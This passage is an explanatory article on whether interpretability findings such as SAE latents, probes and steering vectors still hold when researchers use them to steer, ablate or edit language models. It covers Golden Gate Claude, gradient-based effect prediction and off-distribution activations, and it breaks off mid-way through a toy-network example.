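# Do interpretability findings stay valid when they are used to steer or edit a model?

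## What interpretability methods find and how the findings are used

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. Much of the work consists of finding a part of the network that corresponds to a concept or a step in a computation, and labelling it. Researchers usually choose the label by running ordinary text through the network and noting what the part responds to. Many then intervene on the part by amplifying it to change the model's tone, removing it to stop a behaviour, or rewriting the weights around it to replace one stored fact with another. A label that fits the observations may not predict the effects of these interventions. This matters to people who want to control models, and to people who cite a successful intervention as proof that they have understood the model.

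### The residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are networks that take text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and score every token that could come next. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of the word "plays", whose vector needs information from the word "Jordan" earlier in the sentence. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, small fully connected networks) transform the vector at each position separately. The model then multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get the logits, which are unnormalised scores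 for the next token.

Since layers add and do not overwrite, the final state is a plain sum. Write h₀ for the token's initial vector, and aₗ and mₗ for what attention and the MLP contribute at layer l. Then:

h_final = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Each term depends on the sum so far, so changing an early term also changes the later ones. An activation is the vector of numbers the network computes at one layer and one token position, and the partial sums in this formula are activations. If a researcher adds a vector partway through, it enters the sum and every later layer processes it as it would an earlier layer's contribution, which most interventions rely on.

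They also rely on an assumption about what the vectors contain. Under the linear representation hypothesis, which Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, set out in its barest form, an activation is a weighted sum

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where each vᵢ is a vector of length one that stands for one feature, and aᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) has a two-number illustration: if the vector for *dogs* is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for *jump* is (0.6, 1.8), the encoding of "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). A feature, then, is a direction or unit in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept.

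A network can have many more features than dimensions, which is called superposition. This works if few features are present at once and their directions are nearly at right angles, because the inner product of x with vᵢ is then close to aᵢ. The drawback is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research by the AI company Anthropic, gives superposition as one likely cause of such neurons. Superposition is also the main reason researchers look for directions.

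### How a component comes by its label

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. Given activations from toxic and harmless text, a linear probe learns weights w such that the inner product w·h is high when the activation h comes from toxic text and low otherwise. The weights form a direction, and its label comes from the training data. Sawant and Krejčí point out that a probe can detect that information is present without explaining how the model uses it.

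A difference of means does without the classifier. In the recipe that *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) follows, every prompt comes with two opposed answers, and the direction is the average gap between the activations for the two:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists some closely related methods. One uses a single pair of prompts. Another collects many differences and takes their first principal component, the axis along which they vary most. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) includes in its comparison a method that keeps the model's weights frozen and optimises the added vector until the output changes as desired. Any label for such a vector comes from the effect the researchers wanted, because the vector isn't derived from observations.

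With all of these, somebody has to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that requirement. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of thousands, or in large cases millions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time Anthropic's mid-sized model. The encoder half computes a strength for each direction,

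fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

and the decoder half adds the directions back together, each at its strength:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … 

Here eᵢ, dᵢ and the constants bᵢ and b are learned. Training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂, plus a penalty on the activation strengths that pushes most of them to zero. A latent is one of the directions an SAE has learned, together with its activation strength. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the layer's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

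Latents have no labels at first, so a person or another language model reads the texts on which a latent is most active and writes a description. Researchers can also multiply a direction by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it directly promotes. Applying this method to a whole activation is called the logit lens.

Circuit analysis labels circuits, which are sets of connected components that, according to the researchers, carry out one computation. The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Aunt" appears again after a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally", one part of the head matches it to the earlier "Aunt", and another part copies forward information about what followed, so that "Sally" becomes the likely next word. Sawant and Krejčí describe the work as a cycle in which researchers split the network into components, propose a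 role for each, and test the proposal against the model's behaviour, for instance by intervening. Researchers may therefore already intervene on a model to test a finding before anyone uses that finding to control a product.

### Acting on a component

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Take an activation with two numbers in place of thousands, h = (2, 1), and suppose that two contrast pairs for formal against casual writing gave the differences (0.9, 0.6) and (0.3, 1.0). Their average is v = (0.6, 0.8), which happens to have length one. The strength of "formal" in h is the inner product 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 5 gives

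h′ = (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5)

and the strength of "formal" is now 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Now suppose that some later layer reads another feature, "legal topic", along the direction w = (1, 0). Its strength was 2 and has become 5, although nobody set out to touch it, because v and w are not at right angles. In a real model the overlaps are mostly much smaller than this one, but there are a great many of them.

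The formula does not determine a sensible value for α. *How Far Can You Steer?* notes that values of α are not directly comparable across layers or models, even when all vectors within a layer have the same length.

Steering in the wide sense also includes clamping, which fixes a latent at a chosen value. In the example, clamping "formal" at 7 gives the same (5, 5). If the feature were already at 6 on a token, clamping would add only 1, while steering with α = 5 would still add 5.

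Ablation sets a component or direction to zero or to its average value. Zeroing the direction v means subtracting the part of h that lies along it. For h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), this gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose inner product with v is 0. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) makes a distinction common in the field between adding a direction, which tests whether it is sufficient to induce a behaviour, and removing it, which gives evidence on whether it is necessary.

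Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations in one run with those from a run on another input. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a version called causal tracing with a sentence that places the Space Needle in a city. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 on the intact prompt, but only 0.001 after the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". They then copy activations from the intact run into the noisy one, a few neighbouring layers at a time, and record how much of the lost probability returns. In causal tracing, the places that carry the fact are those where copying restores most of the lost probability. Localisation is the general term for identifying which layers, components or directions carry a fact or behaviour.

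A patch can also replace only part of an activation. If the other run has the activation (3, 4), its "formal" strength is 5, and patching only that strength into (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), a state that occurred in neither run. Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates the choice of what to swap by training a subspace (one direction or several) so that patching it produces a specified change in the output.

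All of these interventions end when the run ends. A weight edit stays. ROME, the editing method that Hase and colleagues examine most closely, treats the weights of an MLP layer as a memory that pairs keys with values, and inserts a new pair by making a rank-one change to one matrix:

W′ = W + u kᵀ

The key k corresponds to a subject, such as a city or a university, and the vector u is computed so that the model completes the prompt with a new object. The edit barely changes the matrix's output for inputs with little component along k. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, changes weights much more broadly. The difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning is also a direction in parameter space, called a task vector.

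An intervention can have two effects that observing the network on ordinary text does not reveal. It can produce an off-distribution state, which is an internal state that ordinary inputs do not produce. It can also activate a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

### Four questions in the word "valid"

When researchers call a finding valid they may have any of these in mind:

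- Does the feature respond to the concept in its description?
- Does the unmodified model use the feature to produce its output?
- Does changing the feature do what the description predicts?
- Does the description still hold after the weights change?

Showing that a latent represents a concept does not show that intervening on it will change the model's behaviour as expected, and the field's best-known demonstration shows how much the two results can differ. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that one latent in their largest SAE, number 31,164,353, was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. For each of a handful of latents in the model, which is now long out of date, they tried to establish that the concept is present when the latent is active (specificity) and that intervening on the latent produces relevant behaviour.

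To test specificity, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score about a thousand text samples on which the Golden Gate Bridge latent was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations nearly all concerned the bridge, while weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes, objects that most of the time the latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples gives false security. The scores and the objection can both be true if most activations are weak. It was harder to measure whether text about the bridge reliably activates the latent. As a basic check, the researchers used the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and each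 time this latent had the highest average activation of any. Together, these results are fair evidence that the latent responds to the bridge, though what its weak activations represent is less clear.

Even a latent with no such blur can have the wrong label. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model and a dataset in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that is active on exactly the sentences about these men fits the labels "doctor" and "male" equally well. The model is choosing a grammatical gender by profession only if the first label is right, and more data of the same kind cannot show which label is right.

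The researchers clamped the latent to ten times its highest observed value. Anthropic's announcement *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) reports that the model normally said it had no physical form when asked about it, but with the latent clamped it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The public could talk to the altered model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that could not wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

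This is good evidence that changing the latent does what its description predicts. The description came entirely from texts on which the latent was active, and the researchers intervened on prompts where it was inactive, so they tested the description on new cases. It correctly predicted the topic, but a description that reads "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" would not lead anyone to expect the model to claim to be the bridge. The researchers also did not compare the description with rival labels. A later paper, *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu, 2026), shows why that comparison can matter. Xu built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector moved the scores for both frameworks alike. Someone who tested only the Kantian vector,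 against no steering or a random vector, could have seen a gain and reported control of Kantian reasoning.

The demonstration did not establish whether the unmodified model uses the latent. When the model is asked about its physical form, the latent is normally at zero and contributes nothing. At ten times its maximum, it contributes more than it did in any text the researchers had sampled. Neither condition resembles the model's normal processing of a sentence about San Francisco. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that the changes in behaviour validate the features as causes, and that the features are "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world and uses its representations. Later in the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that knowing the representations does not explain how the model uses them, and the paper's abstract says that rigorous methods for testing faithfulness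 were lacking. The evidence seems to support these caveats better than it supports Anthropic's claim.

The researchers had more evidence for other latents in the same paper. One was active on functions that perform addition. When the model had to work out the result of code containing such a function, that latent ranked among the ten with the strongest estimated contribution to the answer, which is evidence about the unmodified model. Another was active on errors in code. Clamping it to minus five times its maximum, on code with a misspelt variable name, made the model print the result that the correct code would have given. This bears on whether the model uses the latent, since the latent was already active on that code. But zero already means "absent", and the encoder formula cannot yield anything lower, so the researchers had set the latent to a value that no text could have produced.

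A model may not use everything it represents, even in ordinary computations. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), the language model Qwen represents numbers along a curve but uses only a single straight direction to tell which of two numbers is larger. Someone mapping its activations would naturally assume that the whole curve matters. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large families of different steering vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour, so even a vector that steers the model successfully may not be the one the model itself relies on.

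The bridge demonstration did not change the model's weights, so it could not show whether a feature's description stays valid when they change. Anthropic stressed that it had altered the model without a special prompt or fine-tuning. The description applied to one layer of one release of Claude 3 Sonnet, read through one SAE. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the general rule that a claim about a linear feature is well defined only for a particular model, location in the model, definition of the feature and evaluation dataset. Fine-tuning produces a different model, so under that rule the old description is a guess about the new model until someone checks it.

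### Three views of what an intervention is worth

Researchers disagree about how these questions are related. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) call intervention "a fundamental goal of interpretability" and treat it as the proper test of interpretability. They describe probes, SAEs and the logit lens as instances of one procedure, which encodes an activation into readable features, edits a feature and decodes the result back into an activation. If a feature encodes references to Paris, raising it should produce more of them, and the explanation is incorrect if it doesn't. They also require the text to stay coherent, since control that ruins the output isn't useful. They grant that the edited activations may be off-distribution for the model, but think the additive structure of the residual stream makes such edits defensible in practice.

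Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing gave almost no guidance on which layer to edit. They concluded that finding where a model carries a fact during a run is a different problem from finding where a change would work best. On this view, the success or failure of an edit neither confirms nor refutes the localisation.

Several groups have reported that the best vector for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for steering it. Wattenberg and Viégas call this the predict/control discrepancy and offer a possible mechanism, which they call speculative. Suppose a layer adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector, t′ᵢ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁. Toxicity then has two directions, v for the current token and Av for the previous one. A probe trained on the last token of each prompt, which is often a harmless function word, may well learn Av, which is adequate for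 predicting toxic text. But if the next word depends more on v, subtracting Av will have little effect. An effective intervention would need some combination of the two directions, and finding the right proportions requires testing how they change the output.

Bhalla and colleagues also appeal to the linear representation hypothesis to defend off-distribution edits. Linearity in the mathematical sense requires features to have two properties, which the Transformer Circuits Thread calls composition as addition and intensity as scaling. Composition as addition means that features combine when their vectors are added, and intensity as scaling means that a longer vector in the same direction represents more of the same feature. Clamping a latent to ten times its maximum assumes intensity as scaling.

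## Theory: what natural data can say about an intervention

Researchers usually choose a latent based on correlations across ordinary prompts, but the effect of steering or ablating it depends on how later layers respond to the change. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) find that these correlations do not in general determine that effect, though anyone with the model's weights can calculate much of the missing information.

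### The first-order effect of an edit

Let H be a layer's activations at every token position after the first, and F(H) an output that the later layers compute from them, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H) to H. Steering adds the same edit on every prompt, but the edit that ablates a latent varies and is zero wherever that latent is inactive.

The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes per unit of change in each coordinate of H. Suppose H has only two coordinates, the gradient on some prompt is (0.2, −0.1), and the edit is (3, 4). The predicted change in the output is 3 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.2. This would be exact if the output followed a straight line over the whole length of the edit. Averaging the prediction over prompts gives the first-order effect:

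α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ ∇F(H)]

One backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives ∇F(H) for a prompt. Researchers can use this gradient to estimate the effect of editing any latent at that layer, without running the model separately for each edit. Attribution patching approximates activation patching in this way.

### Why observations leave the effect open

Imagine a layer with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and suppose that x₂ = 0 on all the available text. Compare two candidates for what the later layers compute:

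F = x₁ and G = x₁ + 5x₂

F and G give the same output on every prompt, so any statistic computed from activations and outputs is the same for both, whether it is a correlation, a rank test, a difference of means or a probe coefficient. But steering by adding 1 to x₂ leaves F's output unchanged and raises G's by 5. The data are equally compatible with a change of −5, 500 or any other amount, so they determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect.

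Proposition 1 in the paper extends this argument to any number of dimensions:

1. Take the differences between the activations in the data, and let V be the set of all vectors that are sums of multiples of these differences. In the example, V is the x₁ axis.
2. Pick a vector ζ at right angles to everything in V, pick one activation x₀ from the data, and define a rival response F′(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₀).
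3. For any x in the data, x − x₀ lies in V, so the added term is zero. F′ and F agree on all the data.
4. The gradient of F′ is ∇F + ζ everywhere. If ū is the average edit, the first-order effect under F′ is therefore α(Δ) + ūᵀζ.
5. If part of ū lies outside V, let ζ be t times that part. Then ūᵀζ equals t times its squared length, which can be any number at all.

The actual effect of the edit shifts by the same amount ūᵀζ, so the problem does not come from using a linear approximation.

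How much the proposition matters depends on how far real edits go outside V. Guo and colleagues computed their statistics within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length. Each evaluation group had at most eleven prompts, so V had at most ten dimensions in a space of hundreds or thousands. For the median latent, more than 99.9% of the length of the steering edit lay outside V. Such a high figure is almost guaranteed with groups this small, and Guo and colleagues say it does not show that ordinary text in general varies along so few directions. If text did vary along every direction, V would be the whole space and the proposition would not apply.

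The argument also requires that the rival F′ can't be ruled out, which is true for someone who has only activations and outputs. Someone with the weights can rule it out, because the weights determine a single F, whose gradient can be computed.

### Three ways for a probe to mislead

The proposition does not give the size of the error in practice. To measure it, Guo and colleagues turn the correlation into a numerical prediction. They fit a straight line to the output as a function of a latent's score, which is the inner product of its direction with the activation at the final token. They then multiply the slope by the average change that the edit makes in the score. Call this prediction ρ(Δ). Theorem 1 splits its distance from the first-order effect exactly into three terms:

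ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = s + c − e

The term s comes from a curved response. Suppose x is −1 on half of the prompts and 1 on the other half, and F = x³. A line through the two points has slope 1, but the gradient at both is 3. With an SAE, this happens when the log-probability of the answer is nonlinear in the activations, so that a line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the gradient at each prompt.

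Omitted variables produce c. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal and that F = x₂. A probe on x₁ has a slope of 1, but editing x₁ alone does not change F. The same problem can arise when latents tend to be active together, or when an edit is made at token positions that the probe does not read. For example, if the probe reads only the final token and a latent is never active there, ablating the latent does not change the probe's input, so the probe predicts zero effect whatever the real effect is.

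The term e arises when the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity. It is zero for steering, where the edit is constant. For an ablation, suppose x is 0 or 2 with equal frequency and F = x²/4, so the gradient is x/2. The average edit is −1 and the average gradient is ½, so the probe predicts −½. But the edit is nonzero only on prompts where x = 2 and the gradient is 1, so α = −1. Latents active on only a few prompts are especially prone to this because an average describes them poorly.

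In the last example, the probe's prediction happens to be right. Changing x from 2 to 0 lowers F from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts, so the average change is exactly −½. The first-order effect is twice as large as the true change because the curve flattens as x approaches zero. The theorem gives the distance between the two predictions, but only an intervention can show which is closer to the truth.

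### Tests against real interventions

Guo and colleagues tested both on four older open models, using one public SAE per model and eleven simple tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They chose latents with FDFI, a statistical method that scores how important each latent is for predicting the output, accounting for correlations among latents. On held-out prompts, they ablated each chosen latent separately and compared the predicted change with the actual one. The errors below are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task.

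| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Mean error, gradient | Mean error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe looks worse than guessing, which would give the correct sign half of the time. This is partly an artefact of the scoring, because a prediction of zero counts as wrong and the probe predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive at the final token. Guo and colleagues also tried stronger probes that read an average over all positions, which nearly eliminated these zero predictions. The sign of their predictions still disagreed with that of the first-order effect in 16 to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of average.

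For very small steering steps, the first-order effect had the correct sign for all 380 latent–task pairs and almost exactly the correct size. This is expected, because such steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and a correctly computed gradient has to be accurate at that scale. The probe's errors are more informative. For latents chosen because their probe slopes were large, those slopes were roughly 130 to 400 times as large as the real effects.

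For example, Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit vector was four times as long. Gradients predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards, under a rule that required a gradient-chosen set of latents to have had a larger effect than FDFI's set, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are.

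A fairer comparison of selection methods chose up to ten latents per task on training prompts, then ablated them together on held-out prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than the sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but smaller effects on average on Gemma-2-2B, and the uncertainty interval for the overall difference includes zero. A careful observational method such as FDFI may therefore find influential latents nearly as well as gradients do, even though its scores do not predict what ablating them will do. These results also fit the distinction between input features, which respond to a concept in the text, and output features, which promote the concept in the model's output.

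Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on a truthfulness probe in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. They ranked SAE latents once by how closely each latent's direction matched the probe's weights, and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent. Only about 12% of the top latents in one ranking were also at the top of the other. Ablating these shared latents flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Ablating an equal number of top latents found only in the probe ranking flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%.

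When Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. They also built a third list based on both how active each latent was on the prompts and how well it matched the probe. Sixteen latents from this list flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as the sixteen that best matched the probe's weights. The third list used no gradients of the model's answer, so some of the failure came from relying on the probe's weights alone rather than from using observational data.

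### Where gradients stop being accurate

Guo and colleagues repeated the steering with larger steps. When the step equaled the latent's highest observed activation, the first-order effect still had the correct sign for 93 to 98% of latents. For the latents FDFI had selected, the actual response per unit of steering differed from the first-order effect by more than half that effect's size in 4 to 24% of cases, depending on the model. With steps five times as large, that share was 65 to 74%.

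Gradients also became worse at identifying the most responsive of a task's candidate latents as the steps grew larger. They identified it in all 28 combinations of model and task with a step of one standard deviation, in 16 with a step of one maximum activation, and in 5 with a step of five times the maximum. Random choice would identify it in about 3. Anthropic clamped its Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation, well beyond the range of this test.

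Gradient predictions can also fail when edits are combined. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, gradients predicted the effects of two single ablations well. But ablating FDFI's ten latents together lowered the log-probability of "Italian" by 0.14 standard deviations, whereas the summed predictions implied a rise of 0.18.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, explain where most of this error comes from. If δ is the change in an activation and C is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, the largest missing term is

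½ δᵀ C δ

Doubling the edit doubles the first-order prediction but quadruples the second-order term. Most of the curvature in C comes from the layers after the edited component, so inspecting the component alone doesn't show how large the curvature is. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

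For the five most influential components in each test, mostly attention heads, the typical error of attribution patching ranged from 7 to 69% of the spread of true effects. It was 15 to 22% on a task about which of two people received an object, and 42 to 69% on factual recall. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by actual patching but 27th by gradients. An extra backward pass can estimate the missing term and flag suspect components. Adding that estimate in five small steps cut GPT-2's error on the task about people from 18 to 3%, but cut Gemma-2-9B's error on factual recall only from 61 to 57%. These errors are compatible with the high rate of correct signs in the ablation tests, because a prediction can have the right sign and a badly wrong size. They also concern larger changes than those in the ablation tests, made to different parts of the network.

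Even a good estimate of curvature at the starting point would miss a pathway whose units are inactive there, because its gradient is zero until the edit activates them. Gradients are therefore best for narrowing thousands of candidates to a short list, which researchers can then test by intervening at the strength they intend to use.

### Why one direction works in some contexts and fails in others

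An average over prompts can hide large differences between them. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring how similar a feature's effects are when researchers repeat the same intervention in different contexts. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect in a single context into factors.

They measure the expression of a concept by the total probability of the tokens that go with it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let p be the model's next-token probabilities, and let r be a list with a 1 for every concept token and a 0 for every other token. If v is the steering direction and J the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation, then Jv lists the first-order logit changes from one unit of steering. The model converts logits to probabilities with the softmax function, under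 which each token's probability changes, to first order, by

pᵢ × (its logit change − the average logit change)

where the average weights every token by its probability. Summing this over the concept's tokens gives the covariance of r and Jv, and a covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

change in concept probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call σ(Jv) capacity. It measures how much a step along v changes the output. In all four models they studied, capacity was concentrated in a few directions, typically the equivalent of 23 to 47, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Difference-of-means directions had 26% more capacity than probe directions. The concentration may help to explain the result in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that different edits can have the same effect, which is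 the mirror image of Proposition 1. If Jv₀ = 0, adding v₀ to a steering vector leaves the output unchanged to first order. But the important directions vary with the context, so two vectors that are equivalent on one prompt may not be on another.

Responsiveness, σ(r), equals √(q(1 − q)) when the concept's tokens have a total probability of q. It is 0.5 when q is 50% but only about 0.1 when q is 1%. A concept is therefore hard to promote when the context gives it almost no probability, and there is little left to gain when q is close to 1. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the top 2.5%. Random directions showed the same pattern, which suggests that the context imposes this limit regardless of the direction.

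Alignment, corr(r, Jv), measures whether the logits that rise under steering belong to the concept. When alignment is negative, steering towards the concept suppresses it. Shafran and Geva computed the most effective direction for a concept in one context and tested it in another. On average, its alignment in the second context was less than 10% of that of the second context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later layers.

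They then steered with difference-of-means directions for 50 concepts on 16,000 passages of web text, and compared cases in the top and bottom quarter for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. In a small example, they measured the first-order effect of a "green" direction on the next word after the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The final position had the highest capacity, but its alignment was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Steering at "green" had 3.2 times the effect of steering at the final position.

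This analysis led to what they call causal probes. For each concept, they averaged the sensitivity of the output over many contexts, kept the 128 directions with the most capacity, and trained an ordinary linear probe restricted to those directions. Another language model then scored the steered text for presence of the concept and for fluency. Compared with unrestricted probes, the median steering score rose by 118% on Gemma-2-9B, 57% on Qwen-2.5-7B, 23% on Mistral-7B and 17% on Llama-3.1-8B. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. A probe can therefore keep most of its accuracy without the directions that barely affect the output. The gain is more modest when causal probes are judged as a steering method, because they often did only about as well as a plain difference of means.

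Shafran and Geva also used gradients to decide where to steer. At every generated token, they computed the first-order effect of each earlier position and steered only at the best quarter of those positions. This beat steering at the same number of random positions in 19 of 20 settings, by 44% on average.

Proposition 1 thus limits what observation can show, not interpretability as a whole. Researchers can use gradients to measure how much an observed association differs from the effect of a small edit, and can sometimes use the result to choose a better direction or position. This requires the model's weights, so a published list of latents and descriptions is not enough. Researchers also have to choose in advance which output to measure. The gradient of the log-probability of "Turkish" predicts how an ablation will change that answer, but doesn't show how it will change other answers or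 whether the latent's description is correct.

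## Toy networks: edits that create states the model never reaches

A large edit can switch on units that a gradient misses. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built a network small enough to check by hand in which this happens. The intervention gives the expected answer, but through a unit that no natural input activates. They also found that common interventions routinely produce off-distribution states, which makes this kind of failure possible.

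### How an edit leaves the natural region

Suppose that the natural activations of one class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. The points c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r) both lie on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of c + (r, 0) into c + (0, r) gives c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2

or about 1.41r. Each coordinate has a value that occurs naturally, but the two values never occur together.

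Grant and colleagues prove more generally that a region no coordinate swap can leave must contain every combination of the values its coordinates take. The only convex regions that do are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, so a ball, an ellipse or a tilted box always contains some pair of points whose swap lands outside. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, but if the points are spread evenly over the disc, about 9.5% of random swaps leave it. DAS swaps coordinates after a learned change of basis, so the same argument applies in the new coordinates.

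To see whether this happens in language models, Grant and colleagues compared natural and intervened activations for three methods. They added mean-difference vectors to activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 100 contexts. They passed 2,000 activations of the same model through an SAE and back, without editing any latent. They also collected 1,000 states that DAS had patched in a 7-billion-parameter model. They measured the difference using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one set have to move to match the other set. For all three methods, the intervened activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the conclusions people have drawn with these methods.

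The SAE result shows that passing a plain reconstruction to the later layers takes the activations outside their natural distribution, even when no latent has been changed. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found the same using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of activations. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SAE reconstructions were at a distance of 6.91 from real activations, while two samples of real activations were 2.60 apart. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the distances were 1.99 and 0.22.

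In a stricter sense, nearly every steered state is off-distribution. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that an activation steered with a difference-of-means vector almost surely matches none that any prompt produces. Prompts are countable, so their activations form a countable set of points in a continuous space, and a shifted point would land on another of them only by coincidence. Even if the vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the states almost surely differ at the next. Mishra and colleagues also tested three models with at most about a billion parameters, searching the whole vocabulary at each position for the token that produced a given activation. The search recovered prompts from their natural activations but failed at the first token every time for steered ones. The nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt,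 which produces ordinary text without steering.

However, exact equality is a demanding standard. Adding a vector a millionth as long would still almost surely produce a state that no prompt can, so the theorem doesn't distinguish small edits from large ones. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a steered state can come to a natural one. The later layers may also process a state normally even if no prompt produces it.

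### A flip through a silent unit

The network that Grant and colleagues use to show the opposite takes four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and feeds them to three hidden units. The weights and constants are:

```
      x₁     x₂     x₃    x₄    constant
u₁    0.75   0.25    0    0.5    −0.5
u₂    0      1       0    0      −0.5
u₃    1      1      −1   −1       0
```

Each unit outputs its weighted sum plus the constant, or zero if that total is negative. The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. There are two natural inputs to this layer in each class:

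A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) and A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0)

B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) and B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1)

For A₁, the total for u₁ is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The total for u₂ is −0.5 and the total for u₃ is 1 − 1 = 0, so both output zero. The score is 0.25. For A₂, only u₂ is active, at 0.5. No unit is active for B₁ or B₂. Therefore, u₃ outputs zero on all four natural inputs.

The average of class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the average of class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5). Subtracting gives the mean-difference vector

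δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5)

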